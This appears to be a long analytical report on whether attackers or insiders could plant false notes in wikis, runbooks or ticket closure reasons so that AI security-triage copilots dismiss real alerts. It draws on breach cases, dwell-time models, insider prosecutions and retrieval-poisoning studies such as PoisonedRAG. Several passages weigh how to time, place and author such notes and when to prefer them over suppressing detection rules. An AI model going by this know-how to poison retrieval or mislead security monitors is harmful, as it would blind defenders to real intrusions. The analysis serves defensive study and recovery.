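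The Hacker News' *Atlassian Data Center Flaw Draws Exploitation Attempts Within Two Hours* (2026) reports that on certain Jira installations, one of the files the flaw exposes stores credentials that can lead to administrator rights. An administrator can create users and change their permissions, so on those servers a flaw that only lets intruders read files could lead to write access.

The security firm Previdian recorded 15 attack attempts from three internet addresses on its honeypots (decoy servers set up to attract attacks), the first within two hours of researchers publishing technical details. Kovacs (2026) reported the same pattern in *Attackers Target Critical Atlassian Vulnerability Within Hours of PoC Publication*, and CrowdSec's *Atlassian CVE-2026-21589* (2026) reported that 89 addresses had sent matching requests by 12 October. These figures count attempts, so they don't show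 how many real wikis or ticket systems anyone entered, and requests to a decoy don't show what the senders would have done with a real system.

In the same month, agents run by the security startup Cathedral reached some of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems through ordinary business software from other suppliers, as Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Cathedral says the agents could see Slack messages, meeting transcripts and salary information. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This was not a criminal breach, because Cathedral worked under Anthropic's authorised programme for reporting vulnerabilities. The companies still disagree about how serious it was, and neither says whether the agents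 could have changed the records. Write access to HR data would matter because some triage tools, such as Elastic's, check it before giving a verdict.

### Reading and writing compared

MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques seen in real intrusions, has separate entries for reading internal documents and altering stored data. *Data from Information Repositories*, listed under collection, covers searching or copying from places such as Confluence, SharePoint and code repositories. *Stored Data Manipulation* covers inserting, deleting or changing data to influence a decision or hide activity. MITRE lists it under impact, alongside destroying data and encrypting it for ransom. A planted note would fall under *Stored Data Manipulation*, although it is usually meant to keep an intrusion going rather than to cause the final damage.

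The FBI and CISA use these entries to classify Scattered Spider's behaviour. Their tables list SharePoint and code repositories under collection. They list encryption and the theft of data and money under impact, but not data manipulation.

Other intruders have altered records to deceive staff. APT38, a North Korean group, used malware to change and delete records in the databases that banks use for SWIFT, the international payment messaging system. When thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016, malware also interfered with the printed confirmations that might have alerted employees to the transfers. These were payment records read by people rather than copilots, but the intruders had the same aim as someone planting a false note. They wanted a real attack to look like normal business long enough to succeed.

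The table shows what the intruders read and whether they could have added or changed anything. "Probably" marks answers inferred from the kind of account or flaw, since victims seldom publish the permissions an intruder had.

| Case | What the intruders could read | Could they write? | Edits to wiki pages, runbooks or tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | 202 wiki pages, 36 tickets and 120 code repositories viewed | Yes in Jira; probably in the wiki | None reported, in a detailed account |
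| Lapsus$, 2021–22 | Confluence, Jira, SharePoint, Teams, Slack | Yes, where the group took privileged accounts | None reported; the group deleted whole systems and redirected email |
| Scattered Spider, to June 2025 | SharePoint, Slack, Teams, email, response calls | Probably, with ordinary employee accounts | None reported; the group created new identities |
| Jira thefts attributed to HellCat, 2024–25 | Tickets and project records | Probably, with employee logins | None mentioned in the companies' statements |
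| ServiceNow flaws, 2024 | Depends on the server | Probably, by running code | Not known |
| SharePoint flaws, 2025 | All content on an affected server | Yes | Not known |
| Atlassian Data Center flaw, October 2026 | Certain application files | Only if those files expose an administrator's credentials | Not known; the published counts are of attempts |
| Cathedral's test of Anthropic, October 2026 | Slack messages, transcripts, HR data | Not stated | None reported; an authorised test |

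These cases bear on the first condition in the chain of four given at the start, that an attacker can write to an operational document. Attackers clearly could at Cloudflare and in some of the Lapsus$ breaches, and probably could in several others. The cases can't show how often this happens, because companies that find an intruder in their wiki and publish the details are a small and unusual sample. They also don't show whether a copilot would have retrieved a false page or treated it as true.

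### What the lack of reported edits is worth

How far silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely the victim was to find an edit and publish it. Suppose that before reading the victim's account, someone thinks there is a probability q that the intruder planted a note. Let r be the probability that the victim would have found such a note and reported it. If the account then mentions no edit, the probability becomes

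P(planted | no report) = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

If q is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the victim would have reported an edit 80% of the time, the lack of a report lowers the estimate to about 5%. If the victim would have reported an edit only 10% of the time, the estimate is still about 18%. Cloudflare may be near the first case, and most of the others are probably closer to the second.

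One reason is that investigators have to establish quickly what an intruder stole. Customers, regulators and insurers ask about exposed data, and the law often requires the company to notify the people affected. The company normally has no such duty when an intruder adds a line to a server's wiki page. Finding that line is also separate work, because investigators have to list every edit from a compromised account and check whether each one is true. They first have to identify the accounts the intruder used, including any new ones like the account Cloudflare's intruder created.

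The supplier often can't help either. According to *【緊急】Atlassian Data Center製品 CVE-2026-21589* (2026), on the Japanese technology blog FORSMILE, Atlassian told customers who host its software themselves that it could not confirm whether the October flaw had affected them, and asked their security teams to check their access logs. A company that keeps those logs for only a few weeks may never find out. Even complete logs won't show whether a sentence on a page is false, because they record requests to the server.

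In their joint advisories, the FBI and CISA describe what Scattered Spider typically does across many victims, so they might leave out a single altered runbook at one company even if investigators had found it.

If a false note leads an analyst or a copilot to close the alert, there may be no investigation in which anyone would find the note. The notes most likely to be found are those that failed, or those at a company that discovered the intruder some other way. Published accounts of breaches would therefore undercount successful notes even if every victim searched carefully.

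There are also good reasons to think that few intruders had tried this by 2023. Microsoft announced Security Copilot in March of that year and put it on general sale in April 2024, so the Lapsus$ attacks came before the product existed and Cloudflare's intruder struck before most companies could buy it. A false page could still have misled a human analyst, but only if a busy analyst looked it up. Intruders could instead use a real employee's account to make their activity resemble ordinary work, and editing a page leaves a record that may later help investigators. These reasons explain the older intrusions better than the newer ones, because several triage products now routinely look up past cases or recorded exceptions, which gives an intruder more reason to change them.

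## Do intruders have enough time for a planted note to work?

Patient intruders usually have enough time, but those who finish within a few days often don't. A planted note can help them only between the time the copilot can first read it and the time someone discovers the intrusion another way. Half of the intrusions that one large incident response firm investigated in 2025 lasted two weeks or less, but the median for its espionage cases was four months.

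### Dwell times in 2025

Dwell time is the number of days from the start of an intrusion to its detection. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, covers the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. In *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos covers 661 cases it handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The table gives median dwell times in days.

| Intrusions | All cases | Found by the victim's staff | Reported by an outside body | Announced by the attacker |
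|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all | 14 | 9 | 25 | 7 |
| Mandiant, ransomware | 9 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sophos, all | 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sophos, customers it already monitored | 2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sophos, other response cases | 5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The two firms' data cover different kinds of victims. In the Sophos data, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% of the cases came from customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring. Sophos also sells short investigations by the hour, and many of these turned out to concern a single hijacked email account. Its three-day median is probably a fair guide for a small company with outside monitoring, but a poor one for a ministry targeted by a foreign intelligence service.

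When an attacker announces an intrusion, usually with a ransom note, the dwell time is how long the attacker chose to stay hidden. The five-day figure for announced ransomware is therefore a rough measure of how long such a crew needs when nobody interrupts it.

Only a fifth of the intrusions in Mandiant's cases lasted between eight and 30 days, the range that contains the median. Intruders were discovered within a week in 41.5% of cases, while 38.3% of intrusions lasted more than a month, including 5.8% that lasted between one and five years.

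The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found, which may include those in which a planted note worked best. They show how much time intruders had to prepare a note, but they can't show how much extra time a successful note would give them.

### From the edit to the alert

A note has to get through a sequence of events in the right order:

1. The intruder gains access to an account that can edit an operational document.
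2. The intruder finds a suitable document and changes it.
3. The copilot's index picks up the change, which takes anything from no time to about a day in the products described earlier.
4. The intruder's activity sets off a relevant alert, meaning one that the note would explain away and for which the copilot would retrieve it.
5. Somebody detects the intrusion, through a different alert, a tip from outside or a ransom note.

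It is hard to get the note into the index before the relevant alert, because intruders do things that can trigger alerts early on. In the Sophos cases, attackers first tried to reach Active Directory, the Windows system that controls accounts and permissions, a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. If the index updates once a day, a copilot would normally assess an alert about that attempt using text indexed before the note was planted.

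Cloudflare's intruder had more time, setting off the alert that exposed them eight days after reaching the ticket system. If Cloudflare had used a copilot whose index updated daily, a false comment added to a ticket on the first day would have been available to the copilot for about a week before that alert.

### A simple model of exposure

Let D be the dwell time in days and w the number of days before the note is live, meaning that the copilot can retrieve it. The note is then live for L = D − w days, or not at all if D is smaller than w. If relevant alerts arrive at random at an average rate of r a day, the chance that none arrives in L days is exp(−rL), so

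P(at least one alert meets the note) = 1 − exp(−rL)

Suppose r is 0.2, or one relevant alert every five days, and w is three days. These numbers are illustrative, and no published study has measured either one. In a 10-day intrusion, the note is live for seven days, and the chance that at least one relevant alert arrives in that time is about 75%. In a four-day intrusion, the note is live for one day, and the chance is about 18%. In both cases, there is also a 45% chance that a relevant alert arrives in the first three days, before the note is live.

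The same assumptions show how misleading the median can be. A 14-day intrusion gives 89%, but the figure for all of Mandiant's cases is lower:

| Dwell time | Share of Mandiant's cases | Days the note is live | Chance that an alert meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 41.5% | 0 to 4 | 0 to 55% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 5 to 27 | 63% to over 99% |
| More than 30 days | 38.3% | 28 or more | Over 99% |

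Weighting each row by its share gives an average between 51% and 81%. The many short intrusions pull the average down, and the very long ones can't raise it much because their chance is already close to 100%.

The model is crude. It covers only whether an alert leads the copilot to the note, and the copilot may still ignore the note or rely on the telemetry instead. The model also treats alerts as random, although the intruder's actions cause them. An intruder who knows this can stay quiet until the note is live, which makes early alerts less likely and helps intruders who can wait. The value of r surely also varies a lot between intruders.

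### Intrusions that AI agents run

Both sets of dwell times end before the autumn of 2026, when attacks by AI agents became much more common. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal campaign in which a team of agents compromised the credentials. The six hours aren't a full dwell time, though. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker had first broken into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the agents and sent their traffic out from the victim's addresses.

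In November Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system compares widely used software before and after a security fix, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

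Such attacks are fast but conspicuous. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes cases that the cloud-security company Wiz investigated, in which agents tried passwords in bulk, created test accounts and probed every service they could reach. Many agents labelled their work by putting words such as "recon" and sequential task numbers in account and resource names. Wiz sells products that detect this behaviour, so it has a reason to call the attacks "far from stealthy", but the labels are hard to explain if the agents were trying to hide.

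An intrusion that really ends after six hours is over before a daily index update. If the copilot reads the wiki live and the note is available for about five of those hours, the model gives a 4% chance of a relevant alert in that time, at the earlier rate of one every five days. A noisy agent might set off 20 relevant alerts a day, which would raise the chance to 98%. But an alert is relevant only if the note explains it, and a sentence about one server doesn't explain password guessing, new accounts and strange cloud requests together. For now, most operators of these tools don't seem to be trying to look normal.

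That could change, since an agent can read a wiki far faster than a person and would need little time to find the page that matters. None of the published cases describes agents doing this. An attacker who moves quickly may also keep access for a long time. In the intrusion that McCarthy and Ramati follow in most detail, the agents collected logins and access tokens, and someone could use any that the victim fails to cancel to get back in.

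### Who gains from preparing in advance

Espionage groups have the time and the motive to use planted notes. Mandiant has seen such groups avoid custom malware, remove traces and imitate legitimate tools so that they can stay for months. Planting a note would fit these methods, although Mandiant doesn't report a case of it.

However, the same groups often avoid alerts by working from routers, VPN appliances and other devices that ordinary security software can't monitor, and an intruder who sets off no alerts doesn't need a note to explain them. Even if an espionage group sets off only one relevant alert every 100 days, a note that is live for 119 of the intrusion's 122 days still has a 70% chance of being in place for at least one. For a group that has spent months staying hidden, getting that one alert closed might justify the effort of planting a note.

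A criminal group that hands its access to another could also plant a false note to help the second group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that a foothold left by another group was the way in for 10% of intrusions and 30% of ransomware cases. The first group often installs the second group's tools in advance. But the median hand-off took 22 seconds in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which the second group was at work about 70 minutes after the first infection. A note from the first group would help only if the second group waited or came back later.

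Fast extortion crews gain the least. If an attack lasts five days and the note goes live after three, the model gives 33%, and no note can make a company's encrypted files look normal. Such a crew might still want a few quiet hours just before the end. In the Sophos cases, attackers copied data out only 1.9 hours before detection, and they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, when a copilot may be the first to judge a new alert and nobody reviews its verdict until morning. A note that leads the copilot to close one alert at midnight could therefore help even a fast crew. But most crews already get those hours by attacking at night, without editing anything.

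### The edit as a clue

Editing a page also risks exposing the intruder, which is the best argument that sensible intruders would not edit the wiki. Reading a page usually leaves only an entry in an access log, but changing it leaves a dated version under a particular account, and many wikis notify the colleagues who follow the page. Somebody who knows the server may see the new sentence and ask its supposed author about it.

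Suppose a planted note changes the copilot's verdict in a third of the intrusions in which the copilot reads it while assessing an alert. The note would then save the intruder from an escalation about 25% of the time in the 10-day example and about 6% of the time in the four-day example. If having the edit noticed is as bad for the intruder as an escalated alert, planting the note is worth the risk only when the chance that somebody notices is below those figures. No published figure exists for that chance, but it is presumably small on a neglected page and much larger on a runbook that the security team uses every day. Planting a note is therefore least likely to be worthwhile in short intrusions and on well-read documents.

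The edit can also expose an intruder long afterwards. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average dwell time of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network devices, and warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Wikis often keep page histories for years, so an investigator may still be able to see who changed a page, and when, after the login records are gone. The date of the edit would show that the intruder was already inside by then.

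### Notes that outlast the intruder

A planted note can keep working after the intruder loses access. Resetting passwords, cancelling tokens and rebuilding servers doesn't remove the note, so the copilot keeps retrieving it. L is then limited not by the dwell time but by how long it takes somebody to correct the page and the index. The earlier evidence on detection-rule exceptions suggests that old notes of this kind can last for years.

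After the eviction, the note matters only if another real attack sets off an alert that the note covers. Such attacks may be rare for any one server. If they happen once every 1,000 days on average, there is a 31% chance of at least one during a year in which the note stays up. The risk is higher if the same intruder returns, because they know which alert the note explains. An unrelated attacker could also benefit without knowing the note exists.

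Mandiant reports that backdoors in the systems that host virtual servers routinely survive standard clean-up, and it advises companies to clean and check restored systems in a separate environment to avoid reinfection. Mandiant doesn't mention wikis or tickets, but the same reasoning applies to them. A backup made after an intruder plants a false note contains that note, so restoring the wiki from it can bring the note back after staff have deleted it.

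When recovery includes documents, the team starts with the accounts the intruder used or created. It lists what those accounts changed in wikis, runbooks, tickets, closure reasons and copilot settings, and asks each document's owner whether the changes are correct. If the logs don't reach back to the start of the intrusion, the list of accounts may be incomplete, so the team also has to check changes by other accounts, at least on pages about the affected servers. The team also needs to refresh the copilot's index, and in some systems a deleted document can still influence answers.

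The team also has to reopen the alerts that the copilot closed while the note was live. Any of them may be a real attack, and the closure reasons in the ticket history may still contain the false statement after the team corrects the original page.

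## What can insiders and compromised administrators do that other intruders cannot?

Asking a document's owner whether a change is correct is a good check unless the owner planted the note. Insiders in security jobs can write closure reasons and edit runbooks and copilot settings that an intruder with a stolen sales account can't reach. They also know which alerts their own actions will set off, and colleagues may ask them to help investigate. Administrators, and intruders who take over an administrator's account, can sometimes also delete the record of an edit. Courts have convicted insiders who altered logs and misled investigators, but none of the cases below involves a false note written for a security copilot.

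### Four possible authors

The table compares four accounts that could be used to plant a false note. Its entries are inferred from how wikis, ticket systems and security products usually assign permissions, so a particular company's permissions may differ.

| Author | Documents the account can change | How normal the edit would look | Records the account could alter or delete |
|---|---|---|---|
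| Ordinary employee | Open wiki pages, comments on visible tickets, connected chat channels | Normal on the team's own pages, odd on a page about another team's server | Its own text and comments; usually not the page history |
| Security analyst | Closure reasons, case notes, runbooks, often the copilot's local notes | Very normal, since writing these is part of the job | Case fields and its own notes; usually not the audit log |
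| Wiki or ticket administrator | Nearly everything in that system, including restricted runbooks | Normal for layout and permissions, less so for a claim about an alert | Often old page versions, whole pages or tickets, and user accounts |
| Service account of an integration | Whatever the integration may write to, sometimes the whole system | Normal if it resembles the software's usual output, odd if the software normally only reads | Depends on its rights; as much as an administrator if it has administrative rights |

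In the payroll example, the page history might show that a sales employee wrote the note on how a payroll server behaves, which a careful reader would find strange. The same note from the person who runs that server would look like routine documentation.

A malicious security analyst may not need to edit a page to mislead the copilot. Some triage agents, including Elastic's, read the reasons analysts gave for closing past alerts. An analyst who closes a real alert with a false reason hides that event and also gives the agent a false history to use on later alerts, including those that arrive on a colleague's shift. The analyst has probably also watched the copilot handle hundreds of alerts and knows what evidence it checks, which an outside intruder would have to guess.

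A wiki administrator can read and edit restricted pages, and in many wikis can delete one old version of a page or the page and its whole history. Administrators who can create accounts or reset passwords can also write under someone else's name. But wiki administration rights don't normally cover process records or network logs in other systems, so the telemetry that contradicts a false note may survive.

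Service accounts belong to software, so investigators can't ask an edit's author what it meant. Some have administrative rights, as one did in Cloudflare's Jira, and companies are slow to remove unneeded rights. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, includes 354 findings of poor passwords or excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems. The suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of them.

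An intruder with an administrator's password gets the administrator's rights but little of the knowledge, and may give themselves away when a colleague asks a question that a real administrator could answer. Real insiders can also write a note months before they do anything wrong, so the delays that make planted notes unreliable in a short intrusion hardly affect them. The same is true of someone hired under a false identity, because they have a legitimate account from the first day. Verizon lists fraudulent employee activity among the growing insider risks.

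### Insiders who misled investigators

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the wireless equipment maker Ubiquiti, had access to credentials for its Amazon cloud servers and its code repositories. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* describes how he used his administrative access in December 2020 to download gigabytes of confidential data while interviewing for a job elsewhere. To hide this, he changed log retention policies, which set how long a system keeps its logs. Shortening that period can erase evidence through what looks like routine deletion. He also renamed session files to make his activity look like the work of colleagues.

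In January 2021, while working on the team that was repairing the damage, Sharp posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, about $1.9 million at the time. Ubiquiti refused, and he published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home in March, he lied to the agents and then, as an anonymous whistleblower, told journalists that an unknown attacker had taken over the company's cloud accounts. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20%. Sharp pleaded guilty, and in May 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

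The renamed files are the closest thing in this case to a planted note, because Sharp put false information where he expected investigators to read it. But he put it in session records, telemetry that a copilot would use to check a wiki page. A copilot that checks a false page against falsified session records may find that they agree. An intruder with an ordinary employee's account could write the page but could rarely change the session records.

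Sharp's tampering still failed to hide him. He had masked his home internet address with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through other computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, a brief internet outage at his home exposed the address while he was copying data. His place on the response team may have helped him follow the investigation, but prosecutors don't say that he steered its conclusions.

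Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs for the clients of an incident-response company. From April 2023, the operators of BlackCat, a ransomware operation also called ALPHV, paid him to reveal how much those clients were prepared to pay and how they planned to negotiate. He betrayed five victims this way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

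Martino also worked with Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin to attack other companies with BlackCat's software. CyberScoop identifies Goldberg as an incident response manager at the security firm Sygnia, and Martin as a negotiator at DigitalMint. One victim paid them about $1.2 million. All three pleaded guilty. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison in spring 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July. By then law enforcement had seized $10 million of Martino's assets.

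Prosecutors don't accuse these men of altering case notes or logs. Martino's crime was to leak confidential information, so the case provides little direct evidence about planted notes. But it weakens the assumption that people who write case notes after an attack are on the victim's side. Outside responders often work in the client's ticket system, and a client in a crisis has little time to check what they write.

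A third case involved a cruder attempt to destroy evidence. The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies. The company fired both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025 and disabled Sohaib's access at about 4:50 p.m., but Muneeb was still connected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that he began deleting databases at 4:56 and removed about 96 within an hour. At 4:59 he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear database logs, and 45 minutes later about Windows logs. The brothers' laptops were wiped three days later, but prosecutors still had the questions and their times. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* reports that a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and other offences in May 2026.

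A planted note would not have helped the Akhters, because nobody could mistake 96 missing databases for normal activity. Such a note would help an insider who wants to keep their job, or at least leave before anyone notices.

Insiders altered logs long before copilots existed. A study of government insiders by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI (2008) includes one who modified logs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) describes another, who disabled a server and cleared its error logs. Investigators traced that person through the logs of remote dial-in connections. As with Sharp, the insider had tampered with one record, but another survived. Investigators succeeded in all these cases, so the cases can't show how often such tampering works.

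### How common malicious insiders are

In Verizon's latest data, which covers more than 22,000 breaches, insiders played a part in 12%, mostly through error. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or about 3.4%. The motive in 60% of these was convenience, such as emailing work files home. Money was the motive in 33% and a grudge in 4%.

These shares depend heavily on who sends Verizon data. Its 2025 report put the insider share at 18%, and ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised* gives 35% for 2024 and 20% for 2023. Employees' behaviour can hardly have changed that much in four years. Verizon attributes part of the recent fall in misuse to changes in its contributors and in their ability to detect malicious insiders, who are hard to spot because they use access their employer gave them.

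Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) counts an event as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. A false note on its own would be at most an "incident", the broader category that includes damage to the integrity of information. A note that an insider planted and nobody noticed would appear in neither count.

CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders since 2001. Its *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* describes a collection of more than 700 American cases, all of which ended in a conviction. The collection is therefore reliable about what caught insiders did, but it omits those who were never identified or whose employers quietly dismissed them. Surveys capture some of these missing cases. Carnegie Mellon's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) reproduces survey results from 2004 to 2018, in which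 between 34% and 55% of organisations reported an insider incident, with no clear trend. The surveys cover insider incidents of all kinds, so they don't show how often insiders plant false documents.

Malicious insiders are probably a small share of known attackers, and it seems nobody has measured how many of them falsify internal documents. A security team could reasonably worry more about stolen accounts, as long as no single analyst or administrator has unchecked control over both the notes and the evidence that could disprove them.

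### Why not simply suppress the alert?

An insider who controls the detection rules could add an exception so that no alert fires, which is more reliable than planting a false note and hoping a copilot will rely on it. Detection engineers and analysts who tune rules therefore have less reason to plant notes. This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary employees, wiki administrators or most service accounts, because they normally can't change the rules.

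Even for someone who can do both, the better choice depends on who is watching. Let c be the chance that a colleague catches the rule change in time, n the chance that somebody catches the false note in time, and b the chance that the note changes the copilot's verdict. If suppression always works when nobody catches it, the note is the better choice for the insider only when

b(1 − n) > 1 − c

Suppose, for illustration, that the note works a third of the time and somebody catches it 10% of the time. The note then works without being caught 30% of the time, so the insider should prefer it only if colleagues catch more than 70% of bad rule changes. That catch rate is plausible where a second engineer reviews every change, but much less so where one person tunes the rules alone.

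Rule exceptions are also easy to list. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could count them because the rules they studied are in a public collection with a full history. Remarks scattered through a company's wiki and closed tickets would be hard to count.

After an attack is discovered, though, a planted note may leave more evidence than a suppressed rule. With a note, the alert still exists, along with the copilot's verdict and, in some products, the name of the document it used. Suppression leaves no alert to reopen, although the rule's history should show the change. A note leaves the least evidence when it is a closure reason in an ordinary case, when an administrator can delete the old page version, or when the copilot keeps no record of what it read. If an employer reviews rule changes but lets one analyst close cases alone, a note is the safer option for that analyst.

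### Old notes and honest mistakes

A false note can also be an honest mistake. Suppose an analyst records that an internal address belongs to the company's vulnerability scanner and that its port-scanning alerts are harmless. Six months later the company replaces the scanner and gives the address to an ordinary server, but nobody updates the page. When an intruder takes over that server and starts mapping the network, the copilot retrieves the note and may close the alert, just as if the intruder had written the note.

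An intruder who can only read the wiki may benefit too. If a page says that the team ignores a certain alert on a certain server, the intruder can work from that server. Restricting who can edit the page doesn't help, because the intruder leaves no edit to find, but it does help to keep such notes narrow and up to date.

Mistakes are probably the more common cause of false notes, although the evidence is indirect. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports on a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 354 organisations, which averaged 13.8 incidents a year from negligent or mistaken employees. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) gives a total of 7,490 incidents, so negligence and error account for about 65%. The survey can't show how common such incidents are among all organisations, because every organisation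 in it had at least one. DTEX, a vendor, sponsored the survey, which counts outsiders' use of stolen logins as insider incidents.

It is hard to prove from a note's text that its author lied. A tired analyst, a misinformed one and a saboteur could all write "known false positive." Timing helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one in 200 of the false notes investigators find is deliberate, and that 80% of deliberate notes date from the week before an attack on the same server, against 2% of honest ones. A deliberate note is then 40 times as likely as an honest one to date from that week. A false note from that week therefore has about a 1 in 6 chance of being deliberate, up from 1 in 200, so its author is still probably innocent.

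In Sharp's case, prosecutors had much more evidence than altered records, including the ransom demand and his lies to the FBI. An insider who only wrote a false note could say that a colleague had told them the alert was harmless, or that it had been harmless in the past. The note's named author may even be a victim, if an intruder wrote it from their account.

Security teams can correct a false note and reopen the alerts it affected before they know whether its author meant to mislead. But they should first save the page, its history and the related login records somewhere the suspected author can't change them, because a hurried correction may destroy evidence that would clear an honest colleague.

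## What have tests shown about documents planted in company assistants?

Researchers have used planted text to manipulate Microsoft 365 Copilot, Atlassian's Rovo and ServiceNow's Now Assist. In most of these tests, the text contained instructions for the assistant, and the usual result was stolen data. The best figures for text that contains only false statements, like a planted note, come from research systems that answer general-knowledge questions. When one of the five passages given to the model was false, the model gave the false answer roughly a third to half of the time.

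### Two hurdles

To work, a planted document must rank among the few passages that the search returns, and then change the answer even though the model may have other passages, telemetry or its own training to go on. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described and measured both hurdles. The models it tested are now long out of date, and later work has revised its headline figures, but researchers still use its attack as a point of comparison.

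The researchers tested a system that searched one of three public collections, of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and gave the five closest passages to PaLM 2, a Google model. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with a definite answer, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and added five short texts supporting that answer to the collection. The attacker in the test couldn't see the collection or query the model. The system gave the invented answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, three standard question sets.

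With five planted texts and five places, the model often read nothing else. An intruder who edits one wiki page is in a weaker position, so the results for smaller numbers are more useful. This table gives the share of wrong answers by how many of the five passages were planted:

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
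| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Zou and colleagues also tested texts made either to match the question or to steer the model, but not both. The search returned nearly all the texts that matched the question but supported no false answer, and the model then gave the wrong answer only 2% to 6% of the time. The search returned none of the texts tuned only to steer the model, and those had almost no effect.

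Plain false statements, with nothing added to help the search, did much better. On Natural Questions, the search returned 48% of them, or about 2.4 of the five, and the model gave the wrong answer 69% of the time, close to the 76% for two planted passages in the table. On HotpotQA, the search returned nearly all of them, and every answer was wrong. So a false statement about the right subject may need no special preparation, and defenders can't count on it looking odd.

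### What later tests changed

The 97% success rate depended heavily on how little the collection contained about each question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and got 62% on Natural Questions. When they added more texts that gave the correct answer, the rate fell to 11%, and then to 3% when they added still more. On HotpotQA it fell from 81% to 20% and then 5%. In the original Natural Questions collection, the search had found only one correct text for most questions, so there was little to contradict the planted texts.

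According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), *PoisonedRAG* works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than correct ones. That seems too strong, since a single planted passage still succeeded about half the time. But if only one of the other four passages gave the correct answer and the rest were irrelevant, a success rate near half is about what one would expect.

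Some of the reported successes were also not real. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained the attacker's answer anywhere, even if the reply mentioned the false claim only to reject it. When they checked by hand, this made little difference, but their main test used five planted texts. With only one planted text, the model often sees conflicting passages and discusses both. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage per question and gave the search results to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 answers mentioned the false claim, but 35 endorsed it and another nine were unclear. On Natural Questions, 64 mentioned it and 42 endorsed it.

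A copilot's triage report that quotes a wiki note and then explains why the telemetry contradicts it is what an analyst would want, but a simple text search would score it as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong also told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. Endorsements rose to 61 on HotpotQA and 55 on Natural Questions, so a warning in the prompt may not be harmless, at least with a model this small.

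Better search helps much more against embedded instructions than against false statements. Many systems use a reranker, a second model that compares each candidate passage with the question and reorders the passages by relevance. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this defense with Llama 3 8B in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. Embedded instructions succeeded 67% of the time without a reranker and 2% to 5% with one, while the success rate of plain false text fell only from 37% to between 28% and 30%. The reranker had learned from ordinary documents in the same field, which a false statement on the right subject closely resembles.

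The choice of model also matters. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) gave five models a pair of planted documents along with five harmless ones and checked whether the answer repeated the dangerous security advice in the planted pair. GPT-5.3 did so in 7 of 15 cases and Llama 4 in 14 of 15. Fifteen cases per model is very few, and newer models are now available. The lower figure may also understate the risk in triage. A model may refuse to explain how to switch off a login check because the request looks dangerous, but it has no such reason to refuse when a planted note says an alert is harmless.

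All these tests leave out two conditions that matter in a company. A model's training data may include a public fact, such as who wrote a famous song, and that can protect the model from a false text. Training data is unlikely to cover a private payroll server, so the model is more likely to accept a false note about one. On the other hand, a copilot usually has telemetry about the alert that could contradict the note, and the question-answering systems in the tests had nothing like it.

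### Why a company wiki can favour one note

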